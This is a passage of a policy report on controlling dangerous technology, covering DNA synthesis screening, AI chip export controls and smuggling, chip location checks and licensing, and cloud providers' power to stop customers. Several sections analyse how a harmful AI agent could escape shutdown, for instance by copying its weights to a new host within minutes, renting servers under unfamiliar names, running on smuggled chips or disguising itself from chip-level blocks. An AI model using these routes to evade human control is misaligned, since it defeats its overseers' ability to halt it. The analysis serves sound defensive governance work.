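The American bill has sponsors from both parties, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar. It would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The European proposal has heavier penalties, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

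### Does one careless supplier undo the rest?

IFP rejects the view that a screening law covering most of the market would achieve little because a single company that doesn't screen is enough to supply an attacker. It compares screening to LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in cars so that police could find them if they were stolen. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which ones did. In IFP's model of DNA screening, there is almost no benefit when few suppliers screen, but the benefit rises quickly once more than 50 to 60 percent do. IFP proposes a target of 80 percent of companies screening, with 90 percent of suppliers recognising dangerous orders in realistic tests.

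Suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen orders and each recognises nine dangerous orders in ten. A buyer who picks a supplier at random then has a 72 percent chance of being detected (0.8 × 0.9), enough to deter many people, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid that risk. IFP therefore opposes publishing lists of companies that screen. The new American policy nevertheless requires the health department to maintain a public list of approved suppliers so that researchers know where they may buy, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. Some unlisted companies will also screen, so the list leaves some uncertainty, but a law that covered every supplier would avoid the conflict between deterring dangerous buyers and informing researchers.

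The comparison with car theft is also limited because a thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, while a person planning a biological attack might need to succeed only once. Deterrence still reduces the number of attempts, since a failed order can bring a visit from the police, but it cannot guarantee that none succeeds.

### Split responsibility and machines on the bench

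Suppliers generally do not know what their customers buy elsewhere, so each may see too little to recognise a dangerous project. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, proposed in 2004 that a central clearing house should look for related orders across the industry. Suppliers still have reasons not to share this information, because customers regard their orders as trade secrets and a supplier that reports an innocent scientist may lose the customer. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for a legal safe harbour to protect suppliers that share information. The reports that screening services must now send to federal authorities could provide some of this information, though only about orders that somebody has already flagged.

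Benchtop synthesisers may eventually leave suppliers unable to check what some customers are making, because the machines produce DNA in the user's own laboratory and no company receives an order to inspect. Under the November policy, the machine itself must block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Like DJI's geofence for drones, this lets a manufacturer restrict a product after selling it, but here the government requires the restriction for sales to federally funded laboratories instead of leaving the choice to the manufacturer.

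The rule does not cover machines already in use. Makers may offer to replace them or buy them back but don't have to, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of Science magazine's reporting. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told Science that these older machines can still be misused. Gronvall also noted that scientists can alter existing DNA without ordering any, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals. Regulators still have time to act on benchtop machines because most laboratories order their DNA from outside. But few people are working on the problem, and in June 2026 IFP could not find anyone in the world doing so full-time.

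### When scientists could agree to stop

Biologists once halted part of their own field. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a method called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks. No law backed the request, but no researcher is known to have broken the pause. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments.

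The pause had advantages that no longer exist. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders mostly knew one another. Many had to purify the necessary enzymes themselves or ask a colleague for them. Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who supplied a ring of bacterial DNA that others needed for the work, asked recipients to promise not to use it for the riskiest experiments and not to pass it on. Scientists were also giving up only a few months of work, and anyone who ignored the pause would have had trouble publishing the results or getting another grant.

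Even then, the agreement covered only scientists who cared about their reputation among their peers. In the same years, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to use the new genetics for biological weapons. In 2018, a Canadian team published its synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Epstein and colleagues judge that by then many molecular biologists could have followed the method. A letter from eleven respected scientists could not have reached all of them, let alone persuaded them.

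The rules that replaced the pause did not bind private companies. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that bound only the institutions it funded. Most companies said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily, but some cities did not want to rely on that, and in 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory for every laboratory in the city.

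## Chips: controlling who can own AI hardware

The pause on recombinant DNA held partly because only a few laboratories could do the experiments. Similarly, few organisations can train a leading AI model today, because training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. A government that controls the chips can influence who trains new models, but has much less influence over who runs existing ones.

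### Why chips look like a good control point

Most advanced AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform huge numbers of calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Only a few companies can make such chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and the chips need a special kind of memory that is in short supply.

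Kembery quotes the standard case for controlling chips, in which Girish Sastry and colleagues call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Large data centres are hard to hide, a seller can exclude a buyer by refusing to ship, and a regulator who counts the chips can estimate how large a model they could train. Published model weights have none of these properties.

Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. About 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

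### Training a model and running it

Training a model takes far more hardware than running a copy of it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the European Union presumes a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and that a US order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a unit of measurement, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but developers typically get around 40 percent of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

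To run a model, a user mainly needs enough memory to hold its weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. Stored compactly, at four bits each, they need 1.4 terabytes.

| Task | Approximate hardware |
|---|---|
| Train a model with 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 H100s for 100 days |
| Hold one copy of Kimi K3 | At least 18 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each |
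| Hold a model with 50 billion weights | One gaming GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory |

A single copy also uses little computation. A model that uses 50 billion of its weights at a time needs about 10¹¹ operations to produce each token (a fragment of a word), so it would have to produce a quadrillion tokens to match the computation in that training run.

Running a model for hundreds of millions of people takes many chips, so a shortage limits how many agents a country can run at once. The computation used to run a model can also replace some training. Ansari estimates that an ability that would otherwise require 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or tries each problem many times. None of the training thresholds Ansari reviewed covers the computation used to run a model.

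### Export controls since 2022

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but it has changed the rules repeatedly.

| Date | US decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell the most advanced chips to China | Nvidia sold two modified chips, the A800 and H800, instead |
| October 2023 | Extended the limits to those chips | Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new limits |
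| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Smugglers brought in over $1 billion of chips by July, according to the Financial Times |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | China restricted imports of the H20 |
| December 2025 | Allowed sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government | About 40,000 had reached mainland China by November 2026, by one estimate |
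| November 2026 | Required licences for five more countries and restricted remote use by Chinese companies | Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to halt server shipments to four of them |

Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told Congress in 2025 that officials had seen the problem with the first rules by December 2022. They didn't fix it until October 2023, and Nvidia's sales to China that year exceeded $9 billion. The H20 later gave China another large legal supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the ban, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100s.

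The H200 figure comes from Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the five countries added in November were Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, cite a Korean news report that Nvidia stopped shipments to the first four. They add that Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order. A new rule can cut off future supply within days because so few companies sell the hardware.

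### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the AI computing power in China, but only about 3 percent of the world's.

The institute made the estimate in two ways. The first method added up chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales. The methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Both rely on press investigations and some of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that authorities and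 reporters detect, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 percent.

Trade statistics provide separate evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such gaps can also have innocent causes. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports as exports to China, partly because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it is first shipped. The figures also include ordinary servers, not just those with AI chips.

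Tavenner (2026) explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that smuggling is easy partly because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise them. Researchers at the think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces.

In the largest prosecution, US authorities charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and others in March 2026 over $2.5 billion of servers sent to a front company. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China. Grunewald points out that that many servers would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in Thailand, which has only a few hundred. A supplier could have made that comparison before shipping the servers.

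Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese companies, which was generally legal. When Nvidia checked in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. It later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, after reports that Nvidia's top lawyer had contacted officials about the investigation and that they had then paused it. Nvidia has a conflict of interest in policing smuggling because it earns money from every chip it sells, including those later smuggled.

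Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed smuggling was happening (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In written testimony, he added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

### Did the controls slow China or help its chipmakers?

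The strongest evidence that the controls slowed China is how little AI hardware it has. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Smuggled servers can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

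Huang and others argue that restrictions push Chinese companies to develop their own chips, while sales would keep them dependent on American ones. The restrictions did force China to find substitutes, but the evidence since the rules were relaxed gives only a partial test of whether sales maintain dependence. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term but did not appear to be changing China's drive for self-sufficiency. China had also restricted H20 imports after the United States allowed sales to resume. Since China pursues its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones, the case for unrestricted sales rests more on Nvidia's revenue than on Chinese dependence.

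Rhodium Group's forecasts of the US lead in computing power depend heavily on how well Chinese factories do. With strict enforcement, the United States would have 17 times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2030 if those factories do badly, but only five times as much if they do well. With looser rules, it would have five times as much if they do badly and three times as much if they do well.

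The gap between models is much smaller. Several of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading closed models by months. Chinese developers have probably saved computation through better methods, but smuggled and rented chips make it hard to tell how much. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Chinese financing documents reportedly show Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, which the company disputes. A Chinese developer that used such chips would have good reason to hide it, so these companies' published accounts of how they trained their models are poor evidence of what the controls achieved.

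### How far open-weight models are behind

An export rule can delay a rival's training run, but it does not stop anyone from downloading a model that another company has published. A lead in chips can therefore keep a capability in few hands only until a comparable open-weight model appears.

| Measure | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general capability index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
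| UK AI Security Institute, cyber capabilities, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Comparison on private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The first figure comes from a May 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the second. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* names the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as the best open model for cyber tasks. The last row comes from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong that found a gap of only four to six months on public tests. Developers can tune their models to questions they have seen, so the longer estimate is probably closer to the difference in everyday use.

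Even so, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Companies outside China also publish open-weight models, including Amazon (Ergo) and the French company Mistral (Large 4), and restrictions on China would not have kept either model from the public.

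### From data centres to home computers

Kimi K3 is about 40 times too large for a gaming computer, but smaller models soon catch up with older large ones. In 2025, Epoch AI found that one gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models may do better on tests than in real use, however.

The wait may be longer for today's agents. At an AI Engineer conference (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2, then a leading open model, would fit on such a GPU by about late 2027. His forecast depends on somebody training a much more efficient model. The price of using AI is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given test score drops five- to tenfold a year, and attributed this to competition as well as better chips and methods. At that rate, a task that costs $100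 today would cost $1 to $4 in two years.

### Distillation and scattered training

In *distillation*, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records its answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its R1 model, to improve several much smaller open models. Distillation still requires chips, but far fewer than developing the same skills from scratch.

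American AI companies have accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. The owner of a closed model can look for suspicious patterns of questions and close the accounts responsible. Nobody can do that when the stronger model is open-weight and the developer distilling it runs it on their own computers.

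Developers can also spread training over many sites. Chips normally sit close together during training because they exchange results constantly. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. In 2024 Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² operations, about 1,700 times fewer than a 10²⁶ run. Spreading out training makes the sites harder to find, but it does not reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so it weakens inspections more than sales controls.

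### Checking where a chip is

The Commerce Department's export bureau mostly loses track of chips after they leave the seller. A location check could help it track them. In the most promising version, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip delay. A smuggler can slow the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

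Researchers at Georgetown University compared five kinds of check, and Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and these timed messages met their standards for security and accuracy. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timed messages did. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* also concludes that developers could add timed-message checks cheaply, using software alone.

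The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make exporters track their chips through inspections, company declarations or timed signals. By mid-November 2026 it had not become law, and senators were considering it for the annual defence act. The US semiconductor trade association had called its requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia staff had privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its own location-checking tool, whose results the export bureau can audit (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). Nvidia would therefore find it hard to argue that the checks are impractical.

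A more serious objection is that a location does not identify the user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Megaspeed's rentals would have passed a location check. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, in which case investigators would know the signal had stopped but not where the chip was. Foreign customers may also distrust hardware that reports to an American company. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, which Nvidia denied having. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reply that better tracking would let the United States approve more exports, since officials would have less reason to fear diversion.

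### Chips that need permission to run

A usage limit would go further. Under *offline licensing*, a chip works only while it holds a digitally signed licence, which states how much computation the chip may do and when the licence expires. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) explains that the chip can check the licence itself, without a network connection. If licences lasted 30 days and the issuer stopped renewing them, every chip that depended on them would stop within a month, even if nobody knew where it was. Another mechanism, workload attestation, would produce evidence of which model ran and how much computation it used.

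This is the only chip control that could, in principle, halt agents on hardware whose owners refuse to cooperate. It is at the prototype stage, and the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements would not create it. Chandra and colleagues propose using licences to let people affected by an agent decide whether it may keep running, but only where the harm is reversible and the affected community is well defined. For catastrophic harm, they want a separate safety limit that no vote can override.

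Whoever holds the signing key could disable hospitals and businesses along with dangerous agents, and anyone who stole the key could do the same or license forbidden chips. *Keys Under Doormats* makes a similar objection to police access to encryption. Blocking one agent would also require the chip to distinguish it from other software, and the owner could disguise the agent.

Older chips would remain a problem for years. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued and every new chip required a licence from tomorrow, then after one year unlicensed older chips would make up 40 percent of all the AI computing power ever sold, and after three years about 6 percent. The smaller share would greatly limit large-scale use of unlicensed chips, but 6 percent could still run a vast number of agents.

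### Which controls on running models are feasible now

In a September 2026 taxonomy, Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models while they run. Large commercial providers already use the technology underlying 15 of them. A second person checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five.

The count is less encouraging than it sounds, because a provider can own the technology and still be unable to enforce a rule against someone determined to evade it. Ansari found the measures workable when the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill, but found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Further training can remove restrictions built into an open-weight model, although a cloud company can still apply checks outside the model. Measures that depend on a provider largely do not cover consumer hardware. Monitoring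 individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than counting chips in a data centre does.

### Whether owning the chips is enough to halt an agent

Export controls can delay a rival's training runs and limit how many agents it can operate, but they don't stop copies that are already running, because they only affect who can buy new chips and existing chips may work for years. A government has more direct power over data centres on its own territory, where it can order owners to stop or, in an emergency, cut off their electricity. The United States has 72 percent of recent computing power, so it could shut down more AI than any other country.

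That would greatly reduce use but would not halt an open-weight agent. Even the low estimate of smuggled hardware, 290,000 H100-equivalents, could hold roughly 16,000 copies of Kimi K3, each able to serve many users. An agent that fits on one gaming GPU could continue as long as one owner kept running it.

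## Cloud providers: controlling who can rent computing power

People who cannot buy AI chips can rent them from a cloud provider, a company that lets customers use the machines in its data centres over the internet. The provider keeps the hardware, so it can stop anything a customer runs on it.

Providers sell three main kinds of service. With *infrastructure as a service*, the customer rents a bare machine and installs whatever software it likes. With *platform as a service*, the provider manages the machine and the customer supplies data or code, for example to train a model. With *software as a service*, the customer uses a finished program such as a chatbot. Someone running an agent on downloaded weights would normally choose infrastructure as a service, where the provider knows least about what the machine is doing.

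### What a provider can see and do

To open an account, a customer usually gives a name, an email address and a payment method. Billing records show how many machines the customer uses, of what type and for how long. The provider also supplies the electricity and the network connection, so it can measure power use and traffic, and see which internet addresses the machines contact.

These measurements can reveal a large training run, in which hundreds of chips work near full power for weeks and constantly exchange data. They reveal little about what a single server is doing. An agent that answers a shop's emails and one that breaks into other companies' networks may use the same model on the same type of machine, and both may contact thousands of websites.

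A provider that suspects a customer can suspend the account. If it is unsure, it can instead limit the customer's computing power or bandwidth, which does less damage if the customer is honest. Many providers already limit how many scarce chips a new customer may rent, which would also slow an agent that tried to copy itself onto hundreds of machines in its first hour.

The provider can also preserve evidence by copying a machine's disk, and sometimes its memory, before shutting it down. The copy may contain the agent's instructions, its logs and the address of its wallet, any of which could lead investigators to an operator or to other copies of the agent. American police can require a provider to keep existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a court order.

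### What privacy and encrypted computing hide

Providers generally promise not to look at what customers store or run, except to operate the service or obey the law. Without that promise, businesses would be unlikely to put their accounts or medical records on rented machines. Most internet traffic is also encrypted, so the provider can see where data goes but not what it contains.

*Confidential computing* hides more from the provider by running the customer's program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor. The chip encrypts the program's memory so that even the provider's engineers cannot read it. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips extend this protection to AI models.

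Under confidential computing, the provider still knows who holds the account, how many chips are running and how much power they draw, and it can still switch them off. A harmful agent is therefore harder to recognise but no harder to stop once someone has identified it. Preserved evidence is less useful, because a copy of encrypted memory is unreadable without the key. A provider could obtain a signed record from the chip of which software it had loaded, but harmless and harmful agents can run identical software with different instructions.

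### The rule of November 2026

For years, American export law treated selling chips differently from renting them out. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), but the subsidiary could still rent the same chips from a nearby data centre.

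Tang and Tran call cloud rental "a path of least resistance" around the chip controls. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that China rents the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase its access to advanced computing by about 60 percent.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it to stop companies getting around chip controls through data centres in third countries. Its main requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is that a supplier must have a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance* (TPP) to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered,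 or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. That group of countries had 22 members in January 2025, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

The licence requirement still applies after the chips are sold, so a data centre that bought chips to serve other customers needs a licence before it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, even if it bought the chips second-hand. The rule also covers American chips built into foreign servers.

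Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so the main threat is that they will be unable to buy more chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Commerce may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them.

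The rule separately requires a licence for chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments, which Stan says the suppliers must do monthly.

The rule also removed a control that BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had placed on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The government never enforced the control, and it would not have affected open-weight models.

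Officials have found another way to restrict closed models. In a 2026 letter, the Secretary of Commerce used controls meant for military intelligence users to tell Anthropic that it needed a licence to transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. IAPS notes that the letter did not make clear whether remote use counted as a transfer. Anthropic shut off access, apparently assuming that remote use did count.

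### How many chips the threshold allows

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, a Reuters article, gives a similar figure of 15,840 for the H200, which according to IFP has the same processor as the H100 but different memory. The threshold therefore corresponds to about 760 H100s.

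| Hardware | Total processing performance | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 15,800 | 0.13 percent |
| One server with eight H100s | 126,400 | 1 percent |
| 18 H100s, the minimum for one copy of Kimi K3 | 284,400 | 2.4 percent |
| 760 H100s | 12 million | 100 percent |
| 29,000 H100s, for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days | 458 million | 38 times |

A capable agent can run on a single server, which is about a hundredth of the threshold. A Chinese company could rent enough H100s to run 42 copies of Kimi K3 and stay below the threshold. But at typical efficiency, 760 H100s would need about ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so a company would have to go far over the threshold to finish one in a reasonable time.

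The rule is designed to catch Chinese companies that train large models abroad or serve them to huge numbers of users, not to find dangerous agents. It does not apply to German or American customers, however many chips they rent. An agent with no owner would also have no headquarters or parent company for a supplier to check.

A company might try to stay under the threshold by dividing its work among several sites. The rule therefore adds together *linked data centres*, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. This clearly covers one provider with three connected buildings. It is less clear whether it covers a customer that rents 700 chips from each of ten unrelated providers and connects them with its own software, using methods developed for training across scattered sites. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how sites are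 added together as key issues for public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

The rule also appears to leave out data centres inside the United States. It applies to exports and to transfers in foreign countries, and Nvidia's sale of a chip to a data centre in Virginia is neither. A Chinese company could still rent that chip unless some other restriction applied.

It is too early to measure the effect because existing providers have until February to comply. China's commerce ministry has already warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

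### Two unfinished attempts to regulate renting

To apply the November rule, a supplier must find out who is renting from a data centre and who owns those customers. Since 2021, the United States has tried to introduce a *know-your-customer rule*, which would require cloud providers to determine this before serving anyone.

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft a rule for cloud providers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets. The department's proposal, published in January 2024, would have required infrastructure-as-a-service providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Rhodium Group's *Shut Out* says one aim was to stop Chinese companies from training large models in these providers' data centres.

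*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) came from i2Coalition, a hosting trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses. A small host has to spread the fixed cost of an identity-checking system over far fewer customers than Amazon does, so a strict rule could push business towards the largest providers. That would hurt competition but leave a government with fewer companies to supervise.

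The rule was still a proposal in December 2024, when The Asia Group expected Commerce to update it within weeks (*Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes*, 2024). The following month President Trump revoked the 2023 order that the AI reporting duty was based on. No final rule is known to have followed. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would allow but not require providers to report suspected misuse (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026), which suggests that reporting was not already compulsory.

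One narrower customer check is in the January 2026 Federal Register rule that allowed some chip sales to China. The buyer must screen its own customers and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. CNAS (2026) considers it unrealistic to expect a company like Alibaba to do this when it conflicts with the Chinese Communist Party's instructions. Kraakman's third condition for a gatekeeper is that it must be willing to prevent the misconduct, and here the gatekeeper's own government may want the opposite.

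The other attempt is the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over renting as well as selling. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the House of Representatives passed a first version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and in March that version was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that in early December senators were still trying to pass export controls through the annual defence bill, but it does not mention this act among them.

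The Senate version covers only infrastructure as a service, so a company that rented bare machines would need permission, but one that trained the same model on a managed platform might not. IAPS recommends covering managed platforms too. The House version also seems to cover finished software, which could let BIS decide which foreigners may use an American AI model. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that such legislation would probably also limit AI development in the United States.

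If the act passed, BIS would still have to write the rules. It could choose a threshold as high as the one in November's rule, or require identity checks for every rented AI server. The second option would affect many more agents, along with many students and small businesses, and an agent could still get past it if a person opened the account for it.

### Amazon and Parler

Providers have sometimes cut off customers without any law requiring it. Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, ran on Amazon's cloud. On 9 January 2021, three days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler it would suspend the service the next night. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence over several weeks and that Parler could not moderate such material effectively. It offered to preserve Parler's data so the company could move it elsewhere. A federal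 judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service.

Parler's chief executive had expected the site to be offline for up to a week, because the company had avoided depending on Amazon's specialised software. Parler told the court that at least six large providers had turned it down, and the site was offline for five weeks before it returned on 15 February with help from SkySilk, a small hosting company in Los Angeles.

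Amazon could take all of Parler offline because it hosted the whole site, and it could easily identify the target because Parler was a single named customer. Parler had no replacement host for five weeks, then moved entirely to a new one. Its users could move to similar sites sooner. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues later studied a panel of American internet users and found that, because of such moves, those who had used Parler were as active on fringe social media as before. Apple and Google had removed Parler's app in the same few days, so the study measures the combined effect of all three companies' actions.

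An agent could move to a new host much faster than Parler did, because it can rent a server under an unfamiliar name, while Parler had to find a company willing to host a notorious site with millions of users. Copying Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 19 minutes. An agent that already has a second copy running elsewhere loses no time.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

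In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud, mostly in the Netherlands. The system had been running since 2022. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The ministry kept its other Microsoft services.

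Microsoft had investigated its work for the ministry earlier in 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it began another review. It said it never looked at the customer's content and relied on its own business records, which supported parts of the reporting, including how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands. Microsoft could therefore confirm a suspicion from records of the scale of use, but those records had not led it to suspect anything for three years.

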